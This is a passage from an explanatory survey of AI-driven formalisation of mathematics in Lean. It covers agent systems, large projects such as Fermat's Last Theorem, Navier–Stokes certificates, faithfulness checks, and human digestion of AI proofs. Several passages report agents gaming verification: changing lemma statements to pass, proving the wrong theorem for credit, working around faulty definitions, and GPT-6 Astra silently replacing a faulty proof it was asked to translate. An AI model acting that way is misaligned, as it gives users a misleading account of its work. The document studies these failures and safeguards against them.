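7. They prove the main theorem from the unproved lemmas before working on the lemmas themselves. If the lemmas are not enough, they find out early. They split hard lemmas again in the same way.
8. When Lean reports an error, an agent revises the proof. If the trouble lies further back, Theo can return to an earlier stage and change a definition.

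The facts in step 3 work like the small tests that programmers write for each part of a program. If a definition leaves out a condition, some basic fact about the concept will probably be false and the agents will fail to prove it. A failure can also mean the definition is correct but awkward to use, which is worth knowing before hundreds of lines depend on that definition.

To check a statement's meaning, Theo first removes the comments from the Lean code, since a reassuring comment could mislead the checker. Two models then compare the code with the original text. Each model also compares the original text with an agent's translation of the Lean back into ordinary language. Another agent decides whether any difference is a real error. While an agent is proving a lemma, a separate tool restores the lemma's original statement and recompiles the code, so the agent cannot succeed by changing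 the lemma.

When a paper cites a result, Theo normally adds it as an axiom with a reference instead of proving it, much as a referee would accept it. The group applied Theo to five papers from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and two OpenAI manuscripts. Theo formalised the main theorems of all seven, and human experts checked the translations. Two of the seven needed no added axioms. For the other five, Lean confirms that the main theorem follows if the cited results are true as stated. Theo also found a gap in one of the published proofs.

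On university competition problems that already had Lean statements, Theo proved all 32 in a random sample, at about $5 each. If its true success rate were q, the chance of this would be

q^32,

which is below 5% for any q under about 91%. The result says little about translation, though, because the statements were supplied.

A wrong definition can waste a lot of work. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that left out a condition at the end of a long textbook definition when translating it. The checks missed the omission. Agents then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, until a human expert traced the failures to the missing condition. Agents often write code to work around a faulty definition instead of correcting it. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the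 Age of AI* (2026) describes a Lean library for numerical software whose builders try to prevent this by reviewing each statement, with its definitions, before any agent starts on the proof. The proving agent may revise a failed proof but may not change the statement.

### How often the translation is faithful

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also gives statements and proofs to separate agents. The group tested the statement agent on 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether each translation kept the theorem's meaning.

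| Model used | Turing Agent: compiled | Turing Agent: compiled and faithful | Claude Code: compiled and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 139 | 82 (57%) | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 142 | 88 (62%) | 29% |

Even in the better run, Lean accepted 54 statements that the judge marked as unfaithful. The judge will have made some mistakes, but probably not enough to explain all 54.

Turing Agent had less of an advantage when theorems were already stated correctly in Lean. It proved about 83% of 248 such theorems with either model. Claude Code did slightly worse than Turing Agent with GLM-5.3 and slightly better with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Turing Agent's extra machinery seems to help most with stating theorems correctly.

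To prove a long theorem, Turing Agent splits it into smaller claims, and Lean must confirm that the claims together imply the theorem before any agent tries to prove them. Agents can then work on separate claims in parallel. They ask for a check of meaning only when a claim involves a new concept or an unclear assumption, because checking every claim would use a lot of resources. Useful lemmas and the reasons for failed attempts go into a shared record.

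Chen and colleagues also tried it on OpenAI's October collection. Of the collection's 121 problems in theoretical computer science, 22 did not yet have a complete Lean proof. They describe three that Turing Agent finished:

- One result constructs matrices that detect whether a formula is zero when the order of multiplication matters. OpenAI's code already contained the central theorem, and Turing Agent mostly had to connect it to a different way of writing formulas. It proved the version for number systems like the rationals, while the manuscript's full result concerns arithmetic modulo a prime.
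- A second result concerns properties of random hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. It bounds how uncertain a property can be in terms of how sensitive the property is to single links. Turing Agent proved 27 auxiliary claims. At one point, an existing lemma counted all the links while the argument needed only those free to vary, so the agent added a lemma to connect the two counts.
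- The third result is about adding random conditions to a logical formula until nothing can satisfy it. Turing Agent proved that the variance of the number of conditions needed is at most a constant times the number of variables. This took 108 auxiliary claims.

The formula with 108 claims is by far the strongest evidence that Turing Agent can complete a long research proof, although its proof also started from lemmas that OpenAI had formalised.

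Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026, *AIPROVER*) built AIProver to make formalisation affordable. They started with an open model, then alternated between training it and letting a search program rewrite its harness. They kept each round of changes only if it improved results on tasks held back for testing. Earlier systems were mostly trained only on whether Lean accepted a proof, so a model could receive a full score for proving the wrong theorem. AIProver's scoring gives 0.30 for a complete proof of the wrong theorem, 0.50 for an incomplete proof of the right one, and at least 0.90 for a complete proof of the right one.

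The group tested AIProver on 771 theorems that had no public Lean version, most of them from an older library in another proof language. AIProver and a rival system, Numina-Lean-Agent, can each work alone or help a general coding agent. The table counts a theorem as solved if at least one of four attempts was complete and faithful to the statement. The last column assumes the user pays for all four attempts.

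| System | Theorems solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIProver alone | 36.7% | $0.32 | $3.49 |
| Codex with Numina-Lean-Agent | 44.5% | $1.08 | $9.71 |
| Codex with AIProver | 62.4% | $0.85 | $5.45 |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 72.5% | $2.03 | $11.20 |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 79.8% | $1.55 | $7.77 |

Without either helper, Claude Code solved 41.9% and Codex 34.1%. These prices exclude the work of deciding which of the four attempts is faithful. Theo, Turing Agent and AIProver were scored on different tasks, so their scores do not show which is best.

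### What people contributed to the large projects

Gauss, an agent from Math, Inc., has worked with very different amounts of human preparation. In 2025 it formalised a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Math, Inc. says Gauss wrote most of the roughly 25,000 lines, while people supplied "targeted human scaffolding" and reviewed key lemmas.

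Its next large project was one that mathematicians had already started. Maryna Viazovska had proved in 2016 which arrangement of spheres is densest in eight dimensions, and in March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan started to formalise the proof. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that Gauss completed the final stages in February 2026. Auguste Poiroux told Scientific American that for the 24-dimensional case, which came next, Gauss received only the paper and turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. According to Math, Inc. (2026), this took two weeks. However, Gauss could build on the human project, which had already dealt with closely related mathematics.

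Meta's researchers moved from papers to whole books. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 Claude agents to formalise a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. They estimate that the computing cost no more than a human team's salaries would have. A later system, AutoformBot, formalised 26 textbooks as more than 45,000 definitions, theorems and other declarations. Jana and colleagues note that Meta still called human involvement essential. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out that such projects had mostly covered subjects already well represented in Mathlib, where agents have less to build. They chose a textbook on differential equations to test an agent without that help.

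Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and Claude's version follows a simplified account of it from the same period. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements and shows which ones to prove next. It also stores each statement with a plain-language description, so that agents can find and reuse the statement. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false ones.

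Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. They sometimes told the agents what to do next, such as to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. The agents also relied on a lot of existing human work. They worked from a published exposition, built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two human projects. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) notes that the public account describes the result in more detail than how people and AI divided the work.

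The run produced about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives a price of $50 per million for a comparable model, so the output would cost about $300,000. This leaves out the text that the agents read, which can cost more than what they write. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes a much smaller project in which rereading stored text made up about $10,000 of an estimated $13,000 at public prices. The full price of the Fermat run could therefore be several times $300,000.

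In other projects, mathematicians design the formalisation and models write it. For a theorem about applying a function repeatedly, mathematicians split the proof into layers and decided what each layer should provide to the next. Claude then wrote the definitions and proofs. *Formalization of Sullivan's No Wandering Domains Theorem in Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematicians checked the definitions throughout and cleaned up the code afterwards.

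### How large the code is

| Formalisation | Lines of Lean | Main writer of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Grothendieck's vanishing theorem | 5,000 | Claude |
| A conjecture in commutative algebra | about 19,000 | Archon, an agent from Rethlas's developers |
| A textbook on algebraic combinatorics | 130,000 | Claude |
| Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions | about 200,000 | people and Gauss |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | Claude |
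| Riemann hypothesis | about 17 million | Claude |

Mathlib has roughly 2.5 million lines. Math, Inc. says the largest human projects devoted to a single goal rarely exceed about 500,000 lines, and some took a decade or more. The OpenAI code for Navier–Stokes and the related Euler equations has 48,626 declarations, while the Fermat code has about 562,000 theorems and supporting lemmas.

The Fermat code is long mainly because it proves so many statements. Without automatically generated boilerplate, it has about 19 lines per theorem or lemma. Meta's textbook has 22 lines per declaration. Although declarations are a slightly different unit, the comparison suggests that Claude's individual proofs were not unusually long.

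Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled the code and ran comparator on it. Both steps succeeded. He writes in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that compiling the code took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores.

### Why Mathlib may not accept code that passes

Anthropic says the Fermat code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. The lemmas in a certificate only have to help prove one theorem, but a library also needs definitions that people can use for future theorems.

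Ilin and Nugent examined this difference in a proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which says that certain measurements of a space are zero above its dimension. They wrote the statement themselves, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so that the agent, Claude Code, could not make the theorem trivial. They gave it the statement and a textbook proof, and it produced a complete Lean proof in nine active days. One of them, a Mathlib expert, then spent a week reviewing the proof as library code.

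The agent had made 62 definitions, and the review found only one done well. The agent often defined only what the proof needed. For example, it defined one construction only for abelian groups, although mathematicians use it for many other structures. Anyone who needed the general version would have to build it and then prove that the two versions agree, which can be harder than starting again.

Other definitions were duplicates. The agent introduced `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, which is the same as Mathlib's `sheafSections`. Lean does not automatically apply everything proved about one name to the other, so such duplicates can cause confusing errors later. The agent also proved weak lemmas when stronger ones were true. If it needed only that y is zero whenever x is, it might prove just that, even though x and y are equal.

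Claude and Codex then spent about two weeks addressing the review. They fixed the file names and made the requested lemmas more general, but their definitions did not noticeably improve. When the reviewer asked for a set of basic facts about cohomology, the main tool in the proof, the agents added a new lemma each time a later proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines. A person would have looked for a few facts that covered most uses. Ilin and Nugent conclude that agents do well when a request has a clear test for completion, such as removing an old name, and badly when they must judge what future users will need. This was only one project, and a co-author did the reviewing. The models were from spring 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

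Mathlib relies on volunteers to make these judgements. In a February discussion on Lean Zulip (2026), the community's chat forum, a reviewer turned away AI-written code and described Mathlib's reviewers as "distinctly overworked". Part of the code had only defined a statement, giving it a name without proving it. Buzzard's project still has to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, even though a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem now exists.

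### Who maintains the code

Lean and Mathlib change often, and a proof written for one version may not compile with the next. An old proof still works with the old version, but it is hard to combine with newer results. Mathlib's community updates the code in its own library, but somebody else has to update code outside it.

Vasily Ilin of the University of Washington started Lean Pool, an archive in which AI agents do most of the work. In *Lean Pool*, Ilin (2026) reports that the archive has 211 projects with 3.2 million lines of code, more than Mathlib has. People wrote 70 of the projects, AI wrote 102, and the other 39 are mixed. A project must be complete, use only Lean's three standard axioms, and name its authors and sources.

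When a new version of Lean or Mathlib appears, the software builds every project and assigns the broken ones to repair agents. The table shows how many projects broke at each Lean upgrade.

| New Lean version | Projects tested | Projects that broke |
|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 |
| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 |

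Agents repaired the projects after the latest upgrade, although some projects needed further work when the repairs were combined. AI wrote almost all of the paper that gives these figures, but others can check the figures against the archive and its history, which are public.

Agents also shorten the code, with modest benefits. One change removed 45,217 lines from the archive and cut its compile time by 3.3%. Another round of shortening removed 12,515 lines but made compilation slower.

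Lean Pool also used models to check whether new submissions were faithful, original and well written. The median price of 285 early reports was about $0.20. Six later reports, from a different set-up, had a median of $89.03 at public prices. The project has since paused the service.

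## What a Lean certificate does not check

When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". OpenAI had released a paper of about 165 pages and a large body of Lean code, and the kernel had checked only the code. Anyone who wants to rely on such a result has three questions to ask:

1. Does the Lean code prove the formal theorem?
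2. Does the formal theorem mean the same as the informal one?
3. Is the argument in the written paper right?

A Lean certificate settles only the first question, and only if the kernel has no bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The kernel accepted it because of a missing check, and an old version of a second, independently written kernel accepted the same file because of a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the bug report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Anyone can rerun an old certificate on the repaired kernels, but a human reader has to answer the other two questions.

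### How a formal statement goes wrong

Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 3 = 0. This convention is documented and often convenient, but it means that a formula that looks right can mean something different in Lean.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built such a formula on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For an even number n, the honest version asks for primes p and q with p + q = n. The misleading version in effect asks for

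p + q − n = 0.

On paper, p + q = n and p + q − n = 0 are the same condition. In Lean, the second holds whenever p + q is no larger than n, so p = q = 3 works for every even n ≥ 6. For n = 20, for example, Lean computes 6 − 20 = 0. The "proof" passed all six kernel checks in an online version of comparator, which could not detect the error because the faulty statement was the one supplied for comparison. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, and the pair (3, 3) was a real solution only for n = 6.

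A missing hypothesis can make a formal statement false. If someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean but forgets to require positive numbers, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and an agent told to prove or disprove the statement could immediately return a valid disproof. An extra hypothesis is also dangerous, because if no object satisfies it, any conclusion about objects that do is vacuously true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

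Faulty definitions are harder to spot because they may be in another file. If a theorem mentions a "smooth force" or a "solution", the reader has to look up how the code defines these terms. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, nearly all the difficulty comes from the word "smooth".

### The force in OpenAI's theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f and ∇ · u = 0,

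where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The second equation means that nobody can squeeze the fluid into a smaller volume. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the main theorem is that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force that drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed by time t = 1. The force acts only in a limited region for a limited time, and the fluid's kinetic energy stays bounded.

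The theorem would be easy to prove if the force did not have to be smooth. One could take any flow that blows up, substitute it into the left side of the first equation, and call the result the force f. The equation then holds automatically, but f will usually blow up along with the flow. If a Lean definition required the force to be smooth only *before* t = 1, the theorem would be close to trivial, and the kernel would still accept the proof. OpenAI's force is smooth at all times, including t = 1, and most of the paper is about how to achieve this.

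The flow is a vortex whose core shrinks and speeds up. Write τ = 1 − t for the time left. The core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Its largest speeds grow like τ^(−1/2 − h). Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, which gives

τ^(3/2 − h) · τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

The exponent is positive, so the energy of the core goes to zero even though its speed becomes infinite. But in the ring around the core, where the vortex joins calmer fluid, holding the flow together would take a force that becomes infinite at t = 1. OpenAI adds rapidly oscillating pulses to the ring, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part. Further corrections remove the remaining errors and leave a smooth force.

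This theorem does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so without the force it would never move. The Clay Mathematics Institute officially describes the problem in four versions. In versions A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space or in a periodic box. In versions C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown in those settings. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how separate groups of agents worked on the two sides. The agents proved C and D, which settles the problem as the institute poses it but leaves the unforced question open.

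Alpöge and Buckmaster answered the unforced question in November. According to Tao, they used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved they could correct it to an exact one. An unforced blowup is also a forced one, because zero is a smooth force, but a forced blowup does not necessarily give an unforced one.

On the same day, OpenAI released a second theorem, about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in this case with no outside force. A headline about a "Lean-verified blowup" could refer to any of these results, and the formal statement shows which one.

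### Who has to read the statement

Whoever checks a Lean statement has to know the subject and be able to read Lean, and few mathematicians can do both. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore teach mathematicians to read Lean statements even if a model writes all the code. They expect this skill to become more useful and much of their other advice to be out of date within months.

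Reading the statement is far less work than reading the proof. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has millions of lines, and the statement has one. The kernel would reject a false lemma in the proof, and a strange definition that appears only inside the proof cannot change what the final theorem means. The reader therefore has to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly, down to Mathlib. Many people have already read and used Mathlib's definitions, so a serious mistake there is less likely.

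Readers have more to check when a theorem needs concepts that Mathlib lacks. For version C of the Navier–Stokes problem, they have to check how the code defines a solution, a smooth force and bounded energy. It also helps to compare the theorem in the paper with the one in the code. The summary in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the Lean code, says the whole-space theorem proves that there are smooth starting data and a smooth force with no well-behaved solution for all time. The theorem in the paper adds that the fluid starts from rest and blows up at t = 1. A reader would need to find those details in the Lean statement before citing them as machine-checked.

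Readers can also test a statement on specific values. Trying n = 20 would have exposed the false Goldbach theorem. Models can help by pointing out differences between two statements, but Jiang and colleagues note that a trained model's score for how well the statements match does not establish that they mean the same thing.

These checks often come late. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-written code should be tested before anyone draws conclusions from it, and that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's October collection. About 45% of the 722 papers, or roughly 325, came with some Lean code. At an hour per paper, an expert would need about eight working weeks to read the statements, which is a lot for a volunteer but very little compared with refereeing the papers.

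### A wrong proof that becomes a right one

A faithful statement still leaves the third question open. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, begin with a theorem that a school student could prove:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of it, based on the factorisation

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)².

At x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, so the factorisation is false. The correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square times a factor that is not negative when x ≥ −1. They asked the model, GPT-6 Astra, to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct proof based on the correct factorisation. A proof of this kind can be very short:

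```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The line that starts with `have` gives the factorisation, and the tactic `ring` checks it. A faithful translation would have put the user's factorisation in that line, and Lean would have exposed the mistake by reporting an error when `ring` failed. The model's version compiles, and nothing in the certificate shows that the original argument was wrong.

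People used to formalise proofs partly to find such mistakes. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to check a proof of his own. Johan Commelin led the group that finished it in July 2022. People who translate a proof by hand notice when a step does not work. An agent usually revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not check whether the argument is the original one. If the original argument is wrong, the agent can succeed only by finding a new one.

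The change can be harmless. In another test, the model received a correct proof that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative for a symmetric matrix A. The proof first changed coordinates to make A diagonal. The model left this step out and used the symmetry of A directly, which gives

tr(A²) = Σ a\_ij a\_ji = Σ a\_ij² ≥ 0.

Both arguments are right, and the model's is arguably better. But Lean has checked only the model's.

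### Two differences in the Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and described two intermediate steps where the code does not match the paper. They did not claim that the paper is wrong.

The first is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution φ of the equation Nφ = F in terms of F. Here F is a function on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined, and Nφ is the rate of change of φ in one fixed direction. To control m derivatives of φ, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5.

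The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. One can write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^(−(m + 4)). Solving the equation can multiply this by 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by (1 + |k|)^m. What remains is

(1 + |k|)^(−(m + 4)) · (1 + |k|) · (1 + |k|)^m = (1 + |k|)^(−3).

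These terms have a finite sum over all pairs k, because in two dimensions any exponent below −2 is enough. The Lean proof uses a similar sum with exponent −4, so it needs one more derivative of F. It therefore gives a weaker bound than the paper's.

This difference looks harmless. The calculation supports the paper's figure, and the functions in OpenAI's construction have derivatives of every order. The passage after the lemma seems to require only that the number of extra derivatives is fixed, so five would work as well as four.

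The second difference is larger. To show that no well-behaved solution exists, OpenAI has to rule out a second solution with the same force that avoids the blowup. The paper takes the difference between two solutions and shows that it is zero. One step bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a region of size R. Let B measure the size of the velocity difference in that region and A the size of its gradient. The two bounds, with C standing for a constant, are:

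| | Bound on the pressure term |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) · [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)] |

The last terms agree once the factor 1/R is multiplied out, but the Lean bound also depends on A, and neither bound directly implies the other. The proofs differ too. The paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, which are operations that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about square-integrable functions, but it brings in the gradient. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because its bound holds at every time rather than at almost every time, as in the paper.

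Bastounis and colleagues showed both steps to GPT-6 Astra and told it they suspected a poor translation. It described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes, whereas they found checking by hand slow and delicate. They have taken only a preliminary look at the code for OpenAI's Euler result, but they predict substantial mistranslations there too.

The two examples show that one cannot assume every step of the paper matches the code, but they don't show how much of it does. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalisations of the "results" in the papers, which need not mean that every lemma was translated. It would be a mistake to read the certificate as a check on all 165 pages.

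### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on translation. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials that have whole-number coefficients. For polynomial number e, the textbook defines n\_e as the smallest natural number n for which

p\_e(n, x\_1, …, x\_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x\_1, …, x\_k. It then sets r\_e = 1/(n\_e + 1) and remarks that (r\_e + 1)² = r\_e² + 2r\_e + 1.

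The identity is trivial if r\_e exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, neither n\_e nor r\_e exists and the remark refers to nothing, so a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. With nine or more unknowns, no program can decide for every e whether n\_e exists, not even one that could always find out whether any other program will eventually stop, which is itself impossible. More elaborate versions of the example can be made harder without limit.

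Another convention lets Lean accept the identity without resolving the problem. The function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, but for an empty set it returns 0. For the polynomial x\_1 + x\_2 − n, every n has the solution x\_1 = n, x\_2 = 0, so n\_e does not exist. A translation that uses `sInf` sets n\_e = 0 and r\_e = 1, and Lean accepts the identity for a number that is undefined in the textbook.

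The theorem rules out a translator that gives a correct answer, either a faithful translation or a refusal, for every text of this kind. It does not rule out one that sometimes replies that it cannot tell. It is also safer to write the definition with Lean's function `Nat.find`, which returns the smallest number with some property only after the user has proved that such a number exists. If n\_e does not exist, a translation that uses `Nat.find` will not compile. It might also fail to compile when n\_e exists but the proof is too hard to find, but that failure, unlike a silent 0, is visible.

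Proof search has a similar limit. No program can decide every statement about whole numbers, yet agents keep proving hard theorems. The theorem about translation rules out a guarantee of accuracy, but it doesn't show how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary paper.

When Meta's agents formalised 26 textbooks, other models did most of the checking that the Lean matched the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who examined the results. For one book, Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book and found that the parts Meta's system had proved, about 60%, were already in Mathlib. These comments cover only two of the 26 books, and critics may have picked the worst, but in both cases people found faults that the models' checks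 had missed.

### When the theorem is true but the paper may not be

None of this puts OpenAI's main theorem in doubt. If the kernel accepts the proof and the final formal statement faithfully expresses the theorem, the theorem is true, whatever mistakes the paper contains. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, as does Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, though he calls a certificate an unsatisfying substitute for human scepticism. He writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority.

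This is a good reply for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but mathematicians also take lemmas and methods from papers. Suppose someone applies Lemma 8.6 to functions with only a limited number of derivatives. The new proof might work if the lemma needs four extra derivatives but fail if it needs five. The certificate covers only the version with five, so a reader who needs the version with four has to rely on the argument in the paper.

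One remedy is to link every lemma in a paper to a Lean theorem and have people compare the two. This would confirm the lemmas but not the paper's proofs of them; in the polynomial example, a correct statement had a wrong proof. Splitting the paper into smaller lemmas leaves less room for such errors but gives people more statements to compare. Another idea is to have a model write the paper from the finished Lean code. Someone would then have to check the translation from Lean to prose, which has the same difficulties as checking one from prose to Lean.

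Bastounis and colleagues conclude that papers like OpenAI's need the same peer review as any other. But the certificate makes the referee's job easier, because a referee who finds a gap in the paper already knows that the theorem is true and that the Lean code contains a proof.

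## How people turn a correct proof into one others can learn from

A paper can be free of errors and still leave its readers unable to explain why the theorem holds or apply the argument elsewhere. The work of fixing this is called digestion. Someone has to find the idea that makes the proof work, cut whatever the proof does not need, connect it to earlier results, see how far it generalises, and prepare examples and talks for people who will never read the original. Mathematicians did much of this within days for the best-known AI proofs of 2026.

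Understanding a proof and writing it up for others can take far longer than finding it. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported in February on a physics case in which ChatGPT proposed an answer to a question about gluons and an AI system ran for 12 hours to prove it. The physicists then spent a week working through the solution, checking the calculations by hand and turning it into a paper.

### The idea in the unit-distance proof

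Put n points in the plane. How many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős found that a shrunken grid does much better. Take the points with whole-number coordinates and look at steps of length √65. Since

65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²,

there are 16 such steps from each point, counting all directions, and a large grid has about 8n pairs at this distance. Dividing all lengths by √65 turns them into unit distances.

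The number 65 works well because of how it factorises. Write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. In this number system 5 and 13 are no longer prime:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying gives a step of length √65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, while (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime that splits in this way doubles the number of steps but also makes them longer, so the grid needs more points to contain them. With the best number of primes, Erdős got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs. The fraction c/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, and he conjectured that the exponent must always tend to 1. According to OpenAI (2026), its model disproved this by constructing sets with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

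Terence Tao condensed the difference between the two constructions into one rough calculation, on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). Suppose one multiplies t primes, each of size about T, in a number system of degree D, which means that each number has D whole-number coordinates. For the grid, D is 2. In the best case, each prime splits into D/2 pairs of factors, which gives 2^(Dt/2) steps of equal length. The set needs about n = T^(Dt/2) points to contain them, so the number of pairs is roughly

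n · 2^(Dt/2) = n^(1 + log 2 / log T).

The gain in the exponent depends only on T. Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes. Small primes soon run out, so T had to grow and the gain faded. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow, so T and the gain stayed the same.

The rest of the proof must provide number systems of ever higher degree in which the chosen primes still split completely and unique factorisation does not fail too badly. Number theorists have known how to build them since Golod and Shafarevich's work in the 1960s.

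Timothy Gowers, one of nine mathematicians who wrote about the proof for its release, suggested measuring how much of a proof is new by finding the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. His first hint for this proof is to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him. A later one, which he got from Will Sawin, is to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks a complete list would still be fairly short, and he suspects that a related theorem by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed a much longer one.

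### What nine readers cut, and what they connected

The nine mathematicians published their version of the proof on 20 May, the same day as OpenAI's announcement. Nobody recorded the hours they spent, but one of their references was accessed on 9 May, so the work probably took at least eleven days. They started from a text that people had already edited. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one go and that people then improved the exposition with Codex. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used. He was soon convinced and spent much of the following weekend thinking about possible improvements.

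Sawin made the largest cut. The model had used many different primes, once each, which required carefully balancing their number against the complexity of the number system. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that one prime was enough. In a suitable system of degree 2f, a prime p splits into f pairs of factors. Using p^k instead of p gives each pair k + 1 choices instead of two, for a total of (k + 1)^f. These systems lack unique factorisation, which can reduce the total by a factor of up to C^f. Since C does not depend on k, a large enough k outweighs this loss and the others. In the published example, p is 101 and the number systems come from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17.

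Victor Wang also suggested simplifying the proof by building the number systems in steps of degree two, which are easier to write down than the model's steps of degree three. The model's chain of thought, its working notes, mentions possible "nuisances" with degree two, but these turned out not to matter.

Reading the older literature helped shorten the proof and give credit to earlier work. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built sequences of number systems in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the model's proof had obtained by a laborious argument. The step that produces many numbers of absolute value 1 resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and others had used similar sequences to construct codes and sphere packings. Melanie Matchett Wood objected that OpenAI's paper did not properly reference this history. After the nine added it, readers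 could see that the proof was new mostly in using number systems of growing degree for a question about the plane.

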